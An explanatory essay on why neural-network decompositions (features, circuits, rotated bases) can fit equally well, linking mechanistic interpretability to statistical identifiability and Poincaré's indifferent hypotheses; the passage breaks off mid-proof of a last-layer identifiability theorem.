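# Non-identifiability of internal representations: when several decompositions of a neural network fit equally well

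## What does it mean that several decompositions of a model fit equally well?

The internal representations of a neural network are non-identifiable when two or more incompatible accounts of them pass every test researchers have agreed to apply. The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers take trained networks apart to learn how they produce their outputs. The term "identifiability" comes from statisticians and economists, who have long studied a similar problem.

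### What researchers take apart

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights fixed in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. In a large language model, an activation can hold thousands of numbers. We can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

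Developers design a neural network's training process but don't write its weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Understanding these mechanisms would help them monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its behaviour, and predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. The paper divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description.

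A decomposition describes a trained network as a set of parts and gives a rule for locating each part in the network. Researchers have used single neurons as the parts, where a neuron is one entry in the activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the network is thought to represent, usually along such a direction, and the property is more strongly present the further the activation extends in that direction. Networks may also represent more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active. This idea led to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

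Other decompositions describe how the network processes information rather than what it represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour, such as the handful of components a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. An algorithm is a short procedure with named variables. Describing a network with one requires an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to those variables.

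Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and Sharkey and colleagues count this among the field's most significant open questions. Without a definition, it is hard to say whether a list of features is the right one.

### Identifiability, in statistics and in interpretability

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if different values of θ always give different distributions of the data. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an economics dictionary entry, describes an identifiable model as one with no two distinct structures that are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the data the same distribution.

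Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, give a simple example of non-identifiability. In the linear model y = α + βx + u, where the noise u has an unknown mean m, raising α by 2 and lowering m by 2 leaves the probability of every possible observation unchanged. More data can't distinguish the two versions, because both give the same distribution. Analysts usually set m to zero, a convention that no observation could refute. The slope β and the sum α + m are the same in all the equivalent versions, so Dufour and Hsiao would call these quantities identifiable even though the structure as a whole is not.

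The condition also has a local version. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) shows that, under weak assumptions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. If it is singular, the parameters can shift in some direction without any such response, as when α rises and m falls by the same amount.

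Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, carry the term over to explanations of neural networks. An explanation, for them, is a circuit plus a mapping from the circuit's activations to the variables of a simple algorithm. Fix the criteria that a valid explanation must meet. Explanations are identifiable if only one survives. The criteria they examine are ones the field already uses:

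- circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run by itself, disagrees with the full network;
- consistency of the mapping, which holds if translating activations into the algorithm's variables and then computing gives the same result as computing in the network and then translating;
- interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of value swaps between inputs after which network and algorithm give the same output.

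In networks small enough for an exhaustive search they found many explanations with perfect scores.

The analogy with statistics is a little loose. A statistician does not know the process that generated the data. An interpretability researcher can read every weight and run any experiment on the network, so the missing item is a reason to prefer one simplification of a fully accessible object over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that treats explanations as statistical estimates, handles this by making the choices explicit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an interpretability task by three ingredients: a distribution over queries about the network, a set ℰ of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the gap between two answers. The risk of an explanation e is its average error,

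L(e) = average over queries q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and the task is identifiable if exactly one member of ℰ has the lowest risk, apart from differences declared trivial in advance. If the lowest risk is high, no candidate is any good. If several candidates share it, they form an equivalence class, the set of decompositions that the stated criteria do not separate. So identifiability is never a property of the network alone. Change the queries or the list of candidates and the verdict may change with them.

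### When two decompositions conflict

Two different accounts of a network can both be correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons, features, circuits and the geometry of whole populations of units describe the same computation at different scales. Similarly, a calculator can be described in terms of addition or in terms of transistors.

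Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they share an explanatory goal and a strategy of simplification but posit different abstractions. The abstractions can differ because the algorithms differ, or because the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network. Some differences are trivial. Méloux and colleagues do not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new explanation, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) disregards the order and sign of the entries in a dictionary. It is harder to judge two algorithms that look different but may be equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

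Two decompositions are incompatible when they concern the same behaviour at the same level of description but contain different parts, or put the same parts in different places, and relabelling can't remove the difference.

### One activation, two sets of axes

Incompatible decompositions can fit equally well even in a very simple model. Suppose a layer produces the activation h = (3, 1), and a readout with weights w = (1, 2) multiplies the two entry by entry and adds the results, giving 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Suppose also that a researcher has looked at many inputs and labelled the first axis "French" and the second "formal".

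If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation has coordinates h′ = (2.83, −1.41) and the same readout has w′ = (2.12, 0.71). The output is 2.83 × 2.12 − 1.41 × 0.71, which is still 5. The network has not changed, but the new axes are also candidate features. The first lies halfway between the old ones, so a researcher might label it "formal French". The second points towards "formal" and away from "French", so the researcher might call it "formal rather than French". These labels are not obviously worse than the old ones.

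Turning two arrows by the same angle, whether 45 degrees or any other, doesn't change their dot product. Every angle therefore gives another pair of axes that fits equally well, so the equivalence class is infinite.

The two pairs are compatible as coordinate systems, just as a map with north at the top is compatible with one that has east at the top. They conflict once someone claims that the network represents "French" as a unit of its own, because on the rotated account "French" is a blend of two other units.

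### Three standards of fit

Two decompositions are predictively equivalent for a stated class of tests if they give the same predictions for every test in the class. The class is easy to leave out, but whether two decompositions are equivalent depends largely on it. Researchers use at least three standards: a decomposition may have to reproduce the network's outputs, reconstruct its activations, or predict how the network responds when someone intervenes on its internals.

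Matching outputs is the weakest requirement. In the example, the activation (5, 0) also gives 5, because it differs from (3, 1) by (2, −1), which doesn't change the output. A dictionary that rebuilt (5, 0) in place of (3, 1) would therefore match the output but not the activation. Something similar happens in real language models with steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for two models and five traits, that many geometrically distinct vectors had the same behavioural effect. Steering still worked, but the paper rejects the further claim that a vector with the right effect must represent the concept.

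An exact reconstruction of the activation guarantees the right output, but SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, and then the activation standard is not always stricter than the output standard. An error of length 1 along (2, −1) leaves the output at 5, while an error of the same length along (1, 2) moves it by about 2.24. Because two dictionaries with identical reconstruction error can affect the output very differently, researchers also put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure what happens. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

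Interventions can distinguish decompositions that outputs cannot. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output still equals X when only one of them is switched off, so the circuit containing only A, the circuit containing only B, and the circuit containing both all reproduce the network's behaviour without error. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes but doesn't decide between the other two, because A and B play symmetrical roles.

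If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B leaves out A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes remains, and we would have rejected it if we had preferred smaller circuits. "A suffices" and "B suffices" are both true of the network, so the two small circuits conflict only when each is taken to be the whole mechanism.

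As long as at least one candidate answers every query exactly, adding queries either shrinks the equivalence class or leaves it unchanged, but it may never shrink to one candidate. In the rotated-axes example, setting "French" to zero changes the activation to (0, 1) and lowers the output from 5 to 2, while setting "formal French" to zero lowers the output to −1. These are different interventions, and each description predicts both results correctly. Setting "formal French" to zero moves the activation to (1, −1) in the old coordinates, and the old weights also give 1 − 2 = −1. The two sets of axes give the same predictions for every possible change to this activation, so they are equivalent by all three standards. Evidence against one of them would have to come from elsewhere in the network. Many networks contain steps that act on each number separately, for example by replacing negative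 numbers with zero, and such steps can favour some axes over others.

### Unique, repeatable, true

Researchers often conflate three separate questions: whether the criteria allow only one decomposition, whether a method returns the same decomposition each time it runs, and whether that decomposition is true of the network.

Repeatability is the easiest to measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This disagreement may well be a symptom of non-identifiability, but it is not a direct measurement of it, because runs could also disagree if training stopped at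 different imperfect solutions even though a single best one existed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore classifies variance across seeds as estimation error and treats non-identifiability separately. Nor does repeatability show that a decomposition is unique. Training with the same seed, machine and data can produce the same dictionary every time, even if many other dictionaries would have scored as well.

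Definitions of identifiability do not always respect this difference. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary. This is something one can check, but it makes repeatability part of what "identifiable" means. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats instability across seeds under a separate heading but makes truth part of the meaning, defining identifiability as reliable recovery of the "true" features, "if such features exist".

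Economists have had longer to distinguish these ideas. Hendry and colleagues treat as separate questions whether a model's parameters are unique, whether they correspond to reality, and how to interpret them. For example, regressing quantity sold on price gives a unique slope. But market data reflect the behaviour of both buyers and sellers, so the slope may not describe either group, and an analyst who sees a positive slope may mistake it for a supply curve. Hendry and colleagues also show that several models can fit the same data and contradict one another, even when each is uniquely identified within its own restrictions.

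Principal component analysis is an older method that closely parallels those used in interpretability. It finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Apart from signs, and unless some variances are exactly equal, it has only one solution. That solution is unique because the researcher required the directions to be perpendicular and ordered, so its uniqueness doesn't show that the network computes with them.

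Uniqueness still matters to a realist, who holds that the network implements one particular algorithm and so needs evidence that singles it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls identifiability the empirical precondition for realist claims. Identifiability is not enough by itself, because a true decomposition would at least have to pick out what the network uses, and Hu and colleagues stress that a property may be readable from an activation even though no later step uses it. Paulo and Belrose make a weaker claim for SAEs. They regard the features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space, and decline to call them the complete list of what the model uses.

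## When is a hypothesis indifferent in Poincaré's sense, and when is it substantive?

Nineteenth-century physicists also had rival accounts that fit equally well. Several theories of light differed on what light was but gave the same equations. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) asked what a successful experiment confirms in such a case, and answered by sorting a theory's assumptions into kinds. The book is the first of three by Poincaré that George Bruce Halsted translated for *The Foundations of Science* (1913).

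### Two lists of hypotheses

An experiment gives isolated points. A physicist who draws a smooth curve near them claims more than the observations contain, since infinitely many other curves would pass as close. Poincaré concludes that science can't do without hypotheses, and that the most dangerous ones are those a physicist makes without noticing. He also warns against making too many at once. If a theory has several premises, an experiment that contradicts it doesn't show which premise to change, and an experiment that agrees with it doesn't prove them all, just as one equation can't determine several unknowns.

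Chapter IX divides hypotheses into three classes. Natural hypotheses are ones a physicist can hardly avoid, such as that very remote bodies have a negligible influence, that small movements follow a linear law, and that effects vary continuously with their causes. Physicists should give these up last. A hypothesis is indifferent if its opposite would have led to the same results. (Halsted writes "neutral" in this chapter and "indifferent" in the next.) The substantive hypotheses are real generalizations, which experiment has to confirm or refute. Poincaré values them even when they fail, because failure shows that something unknown is at work.

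The book's introduction gives a different list. The hypotheses it says experiment can verify correspond to the real generalizations, and those that merely help us to fix our ideas correspond to the indifferent hypotheses. Instead of natural hypotheses, it lists hypotheses "only in appearance", which are really definitions or conventions, such as the first principles of geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* combines the two lists into four kinds.

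A physicist can do without an indifferent hypothesis but not without conventions, though the two are easy to confuse because experiment can refute neither. Measuring anything requires some geometry, which the physicist adopts by convention. A picture of how individual molecules behave is an indifferent hypothesis, and the physicist who dropped it would lose only an aid to thought.

The natural hypotheses are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as inaccessible to experiment. But later in the same chapter, Poincaré discusses a close relative of the first one, the assumption that bodies do not act on each other at a distance. He says that it is false for gravitation and that physicists must test it. So at least some natural hypotheses seem to be substantive, though physicists have good reason to avoid revising them for as long as they can.

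### Replacing an assumption with its opposite

In Poincaré's first example, a theorist starting a calculation usually assumes either that matter consists of atoms or that it is continuous. In most problems, the other assumption would have made the calculation harder but given the same results. So if an experiment agrees with a calculation that assumed atoms, it has not shown that atoms exist.

The second example comes from optics, where theories of light use two vectors, quantities with a size and a direction. Theorists regarded one as a velocity and the other as a vortex, but they would have reached the same conclusions if they had swapped the two interpretations. A successful experiment therefore shows only that the first quantity is a vector. It is no more evidence for calling that vector a velocity than for labelling it *x* rather than *y*.

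A simplified version of the equations makes the reason visible. For a wave travelling along a line, let A and B be the sizes of the two vectors in suitable units:

∂A/∂t = ∂B/∂x and ∂B/∂t = ∂A/∂x.

Exchanging A and B turns each equation into the other, so the pair is unchanged. Both readings lead to the same wave equation, ∂²A/∂t² = ∂²A/∂x², and to every prediction that follows from it.

These examples suggest a test, which is to replace an assumption with its opposite, keep the other premises, and see whether any result changes. If none does, the assumption is indifferent, and success can't confirm it. If a result R follows from the premises P together with an assumption H, and also from P together with not-H, then R follows from P alone, because either H or not-H must hold. The derivation therefore doesn't need H. This is why Poincaré can say that the only hypothesis really present in the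 optical premises was that the quantity is a vector.

In practice, the alternative to an assumption is usually a specific rival, and adopting it may require changing other premises too. Augustin Fresnel believed that light vibrates perpendicular to the plane of polarization, which experiment can locate, while Franz Neumann believed that it vibrates parallel to this plane. Poincaré reports that physicists had long looked for an experiment to decide between them without finding one. But changing the direction alone doesn't turn Fresnel's theory into Neumann's. Fresnel assumed that the ether, the medium he thought carried light, varied in density between substances, whereas Neumann assumed that it varied in elasticity. The choice of direction was therefore indifferent only if the assumption about the ether changed with it.

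### Why some assumptions make no difference

The velocity and the vortex are interchangeable because the equations are symmetrical. Other assumptions are indifferent because their effects average out. In Poincaré's example of heat spreading through a body, each molecule sends heat to its neighbours according to some law, but a physicist can predict temperatures without knowing which law, because the differences disappear when so many molecules act together.

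A random walk shows how this happens. Suppose a particle moves one step left or right with equal probability at each tick. Under a second rule, it stays where it is three times out of four and otherwise moves two steps left or right, again with equal probability. The average squared movement per tick is 1 under the first rule and ¼ × 2² = 1 under the second. After 10,000 ticks the particle is typically about 100 steps from its start under either rule, and the distributions of its final position are almost the same bell curve. The choice of rule is therefore indifferent for someone who sees only where many particles end up, although anyone who can watch single ticks will soon tell the rules apart.

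A more precise instrument would not help in the same way with the two optical vectors, because exchanging them leaves the equations unchanged. An assumption that is indifferent only because of averaging stops being indifferent once someone can observe the details that the averaging hides.

### True relations

According to Poincaré, experiments do confirm "true relations" between quantities. His main example is dispersion. A prism spreads white light into colours because glass slows violet light more than red. In some materials the order reverses, and this anomalous dispersion is connected with the colours the material absorbs. Theorists after Hermann von Helmholtz explained it from very different starting points and all reached the same equations. Poincaré ventures that their theories are all true at once, "not only because they make us foresee the same phenomena" but because they reveal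 a true relation between absorption and anomalous dispersion. He takes the true part of their premises to be the part they share.

Demopoulos (2017), in *On Theories*, points out that another English translation drops this contrast between foreseeing phenomena and finding a relation, which makes it easy to read the passage as a claim about pure mathematical form. The relations hold between quantities that physicists already know how to measure, so Demopoulos rejects the common view of Poincaré as an early structural realist.

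Osmosis gives a second example. If a membrane that lets water through but not sugar separates pure water from sugar water, water passes into the solution and raises the pressure there. Demopoulos describes how physicists connected this osmotic pressure with gas pressure. At a fixed temperature, osmotic pressure times volume is constant, just as pressure times volume is for a gas. This product also rises with temperature as it does for a gas, and the value calculated from it is very close to the universal gas constant. In a dilute solution, then, the dissolved sugar exerts the same pressure it would exert as a gas filling the same space.

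Poincaré credits the kinetic theory of gases, which explains pressure by molecules hitting a wall, with revealing this hidden relation. The relation would hold even if the theory's picture of molecules were wrong. He makes the same point about Fresnel's equations for light, which still held after physicists had given up Fresnel's ether and spoke of electric currents where he had spoken of motion.

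A theory that asserts no false relations can still do harm if its unnecessary pictures conceal true ones. Poincaré complains that physicists who treated heat and electricity as separate fluids had hidden real connections between them.

### Infinitely many mechanisms

Chapter XII turns these examples into a general argument. Suppose experiment gives us some quantities q and the laws by which they change. A mechanical explanation adds hidden particles whose motions produce this behaviour and obey ordinary dynamics. For such an explanation to exist, Poincaré requires two functions. The potential energy U depends on q, while the kinetic energy T depends on q and its rate of change q̇, and is quadratic in q̇. The observed laws must then follow from the principle of least action, which says that a system takes the path that makes the average of T − U as small as possible. In modern notation the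 principle gives Lagrange's equations:

d/dt(∂T/∂q̇) − ∂T/∂q + ∂U/∂q = 0.

The hidden particles do not appear in these equations, so any set of particles whose kinetic energy adds up to T will do. If T = ½ × 10 × q̇², for example, there could be one particle of mass 10 that moves exactly as q does. There could also be two particles of mass 1, one moving as fast as q and the other three times as fast, because 1 × 1² + 1 × 3² = 10, or two particles of mass 2, one moving as fast as q and the other twice as fast. We could extend this list forever, and Poincaré concludes that a phenomenon with one complete mechanical explanation has infinitely many.

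On this reading, James Clerk Maxwell showed that electricity could have a mechanical explanation without choosing a particular one. He treated electrostatic energy as potential energy U and the energy of currents as kinetic energy T, and found that the known laws satisfied the principle of least action. Choosing a particular mechanism depends largely on personal judgement, although Poincaré expects everyone to reject the most bizarre ones and prefer the simplest.

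The claim that some mechanism exists is substantive even when the choice of mechanism is indifferent, because no mechanism is possible if no T and U fit the observed laws. The argument covers only mechanisms that agree on every quantity that experiments can measure. If physicists learned to track one of the hidden particles, most of the mechanisms on the list would be ruled out.

### How Poincaré changed his mind about atoms

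On 11 April 1912, Poincaré told the French Physical Society that atoms were no longer a convenient fiction. He said that we almost seem to see them now that we know how to count them. The lecture appears in his posthumous *Dernières pensées* (1917).

The physicist Jean Perrin had counted molecules by studying Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. The most important step, on Demopoulos's account, was the discovery that the grains have the same average kinetic energy as the molecules around them. Albert Einstein's formula of 1905 shows how this assumption makes it possible to measure N, the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance. In time t, a grain of radius a moves along any one direction by a distance x whose average square is

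⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN),

where R is the gas constant, T is now the temperature, and η is the viscosity of the liquid. A physicist can measure everything here except N and then solve for N. In water at room temperature, a grain half a micrometre in radius typically moves about 7 micrometres in a minute. If matter were perfectly continuous, N would be infinite and the formula would give no movement at all. Replacing atoms with continuous matter now changes a result.

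An opponent of atoms could still have looked for another cause of the jittering, so the case depended on agreement with other methods. Demopoulos quotes another essay of 1912, in which Poincaré reports a second count, "absolutely independent" of Perrin's, of 6.5 × 10²³. Poincaré calls the agreement surprising and says that more than a dozen independent processes lead to the same result. The figure is about 8 per cent above today's value for N of 6.02 × 10²³, which was good agreement for the time. In the lecture, Poincaré recalls that not long before, physicists would have been happy if their counts had the same number of digits, and that they now agreed on the first digit as well.

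The counts also used very different properties of atoms. Methods that use Brownian motion or the radiation of hot bodies count degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which something can move. The method that uses the blue of the sky treats atoms as irregularities that scatter light, and the method that uses radium counts the particles that radium emits. Poincaré admits that physicists would have had little trouble explaining a disagreement between such different methods. This makes the test less severe than it first appears, although the counts did agree without any such explanation.

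Poincaré concluded that the chemist's atom is real, but not that matter consists of indivisible units. He said that this atom has parts of its own and would not have satisfied Democritus, who invented atoms as the final elements of things. Demopoulos argues that Poincaré had earlier conflated the question of whether the atoms and molecules of chemistry exist with the question of whether physics can do without continuity once and for all. The new measurements showed that these atoms and molecules exist, but they did not settle the question about continuity.

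### Repeated success and independent measurement

Several counts can persuade someone who had refused to be persuaded by successful predictions, because a successful prediction may add no evidence. Poincaré explains in the lecture that some new facts are new only in appearance, since they are so closely connected with old ones that any hypothesis which explains the old must also explain the new. In the random-walk example, measuring the spread after 20,000 ticks as well as after 10,000 adds nothing to the case for either rule, because both rules predict both results.

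An unexpected numerical coincidence, by contrast, makes hypotheses harder to replace. The molecules of a gas, the molecules of a dissolved substance and the free electrons in a metal all behave alike, and Poincaré notes that the parallel extends to the numbers. Any one of these three theories alone would have been an ingenious guess that another explanation could replace. To replace all three, a critic would need a different explanation for each and would have to treat the matching numbers as luck.

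The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell described something similar. He used the phrase "consilience of inductions" for cases where a hypothesis explains facts of a different kind from those that first suggested it, and he took this as a sign of truth. Demopoulos believes that the case for molecules was stronger because it had a feature he calls robustness. An argument from consilience points to the variety of a hypothesis's successful predictions, while an argument from robustness starts with a quantity, such as N, and finds several independent ways to measure it, each through its relation to something else that physicists can measure. *Science and Hypothesis* already contains an example of robustness. Astronomers can calculate the mass of Jupiter from the movements of its moons, from its effect on the major planets, or from its effect on the minor planets, and the three answers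 are very close.

The difference matters because a false theory can make successful predictions, even varied ones. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Whewell had no valid argument from consilience to truth. Demopoulos agrees, but thinks robust measurement doesn't depend on such an argument. It gives physicists access to the properties of molecules, so they can accept that molecules exist while doubting much of the theory about them.

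I would not draw the line as sharply as these two names suggest.

A sceptic might give this answer with some reason. Every one of these measurements relies on theory to connect N with what the instrument records, and Poincaré's argument that their agreement can't be due to chance is close to Whewell's reasoning. Demopoulos allows that consilience may have helped to convince Poincaré. Robustness also depends on the methods being independent. If all the counts had relied on the same mistaken assumption, they could have agreed on a wrong number.

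### Whether equivalence lasts

Philosophers use the term contrastive underdetermination for the general problem that evidence can support two or more rival theories equally well. They distinguish it from holist underdetermination, the difficulty of knowing which premise to reject when a prediction fails.

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a familiar example of two formulations with the same observable content. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Lagrangian mechanics describes it by its position q and velocity q̇, and gives the equation mq̈ = −kq. Hamiltonian mechanics describes it by its position q and momentum p, and gives two equations, q̇ = p/m and ṗ = −kq. Substituting p = mq̇ from the first equation into the second gives mq̈ = −kq again. Observing springs therefore can't settle whether velocity or momentum is more fundamental. Many would say there is nothing to settle, because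 the two formulations are the same theory in different notations.

In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged the idea that such equivalence is permanent. A theory usually yields predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, for example about instruments or other forces. Scientists revise these assumptions and learn to observe new things, so two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later. Laudan and Leplin add that evidence can support a theory that doesn't predict it, if a broader theory connects the evidence to that theory, so equal predictions don't guarantee equal support.

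The history of atoms fits this reply well. The assumption that atoms exist made no difference to physicists' results until they linked the energy of visible grains to that of molecules.

Other equivalences have survived new assumptions. Newton's laws work equally well whether we take the whole system of bodies to be at rest or moving uniformly through space. Poincaré saw in 1902 that optics or electricity might settle which is true if the earth's motion affected them, but he did not expect it to. In another essay in *Dernières pensées*, he lists among the bold claims of the new mechanics that no experiment will ever reveal absolute motion.

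The spring example is even more secure. The equation p = mq̇ translates any new assumption about velocities into one about momenta, so the predictions still match. This works only if momentum determines velocity, which it does not do in every system. No such translation connected atoms with continuous matter, and the two assumptions had matched only on the results physicists could obtain at the time.

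An assumption is therefore indifferent only relative to a class of tests and a set of auxiliary assumptions, and it can become substantive when either changes. Poincaré was right in 1902 about the calculations he had in mind, many of which still give the same results whether we assume matter is atomic or continuous. He went too far when he added that the real objects behind our images would stay hidden from us forever.

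## What does a network's own mathematics leave undetermined?

We can use the equation p = mq̇ to rewrite any statement about a spring's velocity as one about its momentum, so no experiment on springs can distinguish the two descriptions. Neural networks also allow exact translations between descriptions. These follow from the arithmetic of the architecture, so they hold for every input and can be proved in a few lines of algebra.

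### Permuting and rescaling hidden units

A common type of layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Hidden unit i computes ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the layer's output is

Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where aᵢ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so we can swap two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use this swap as a simple example of different parameters giving the same function. Ten hidden units already have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

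We can also rescale each unit. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes nothing downstream. For example, 3 × ReLU(2x) and 1.5 × ReLU(4x) are the same function, but when x = 1 the hidden unit's activation is 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

Nobody would count reordering the neurons as a new explanation of the network. Rescaling them matters a little more, because it means that how strongly one neuron responds compared with another, such as twice as strongly, isn't a fact about the function the network computes. Some networks have further symmetries. For instance, if two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, we can move outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the function.

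### Rotating the residual stream

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, layers communicate through the residual stream. This is a running sum for each token, which every attention or feed-forward block reads and then adds to. Before reading, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation x by the root mean square of its entries, rms(x), and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. We can fold the gains into the weight matrix that follows, and a feed-forward block then computes

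F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x / rms(x)),

where σ is the nonlinear step. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out, and give the block Rx in place of x. Rotation preserves length, so rms(Rx) = rms(x), and the new block computes

R W_out σ(W_in RᵀR x / rms(x)) = R F(x).

The running sum becomes Rx + R F(x) = R(x + F(x)), which is the old sum rotated. The same argument applies to each later block. The output matrix absorbs a final Rᵀ, so the network produces exactly the same probabilities as before.

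*QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to compress language models, credits the theorem to Ashkboos and colleagues. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation R. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to fold that step into the neighbouring weights too. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, about 8.4 million when d = 4,096.

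If we rotate the stream, we can rotate a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to match and keep the same active entries and reconstruction error. This freedom therefore doesn't by itself produce competing lists of features. It does mean that we can't assign a meaning to an individual coordinate of the stream, such as number 1,205, from what the model computes.

We can also multiply the whole stream by a positive constant c, by scaling the embeddings and every W_out, because x / rms(x) stays the same. Apart from rotations and reflections, RMSNorm rules out all other linear maps, since they would lengthen some activations more than others. Queries and keys inside an attention head usually have no such restriction. A head compares tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector q and a key vector k. For any invertible matrix Λ, (Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k, where Λ⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose, so we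 can build Λ into the head's weights without changing its output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) applies this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarities between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can give those keys different cosines, and KeyDiff would then discard different tokens. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts the choice of Λ, but Yao and colleagues show that enough choices remain for the same conclusion to hold.

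### Privileged bases

In the derivation above, the nonlinear step σ received the same numbers before and after the rotation, because W_in Rᵀ had already undone the rotation. If we rotate the hidden units themselves, σ no longer receives the same numbers. Turning the axes by 45 degrees takes (3, 1) to (2.83, −1.41), and ReLU then gives (2.83, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (3, 1) unchanged, since both entries are positive, and turning the axes afterwards gives (2.83, −1.41). No choice of outgoing weights corrects this difference for every input.

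Permutations and positive rescalings are the only invertible linear changes that ReLU allows. Suppose an invertible matrix A satisfies ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for some matrix B and every z. Setting z to minus each axis vector makes the right-hand side zero, so A has no negative entries. Setting z to each axis vector then shows that B = A. If z = eᵢ − t eⱼ, where eᵢ and eⱼ are different axis vectors and t is any positive number, the right-hand side is column i of A. Subtracting t times column j from column i and applying ReLU must therefore give column i again, which is possible only if no row has positive entries in both columns. Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one positive entry, so A only reorders and rescales. Smoother nonlinear steps such as GELU allow only the permutations.

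A layer has a privileged basis when its architecture treats some axes differently from other directions. This gives researchers some reason to look for features along those axes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them there, because many neurons in such layers respond to several unrelated things.

The residual stream has no privileged basis by this definition, yet trained streams often look as if they had one. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip for machine translation and addresses a residual stream with extremely large values in a few coordinates. The designers fold a rotation into the weights, which spreads these values over all the coordinates and, in exact arithmetic, leaves the computation unchanged. The function therefore does not single out the original axes, even though the trained weights did. One plausible cause is the training algorithm, since widely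 used optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each coordinate separately.

A researcher could reply that the trained weights are the object under study, so their geometry is as real as anything else about the network. Yao and colleagues accept this, and ask only that researchers limit such a claim to the weights and the procedure that produced them, and show that it is stable across seeds and training runs before generalising it.

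### Equal predictions and the last layer

These symmetries relate networks that share an architecture and differ by a known transformation. Two separately trained networks might reach the same predictions by different routes, but Roeder and colleagues proved that the networks' last-layer activations still have something in common.

The theorem covers models of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

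where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model x is the text so far, y is the next token, f(x) is the final activation, and g(y) is a vector the model has learned for that token. Both vectors have M entries. Suppose a second model (f′, g′) gives the same probabilities for every x and y, and that both models satisfy a condition called diversity. Then a single invertible matrix A exists such that f′(x) = A f(x) for every input.

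The proof compares two outputs, y and y₀. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).

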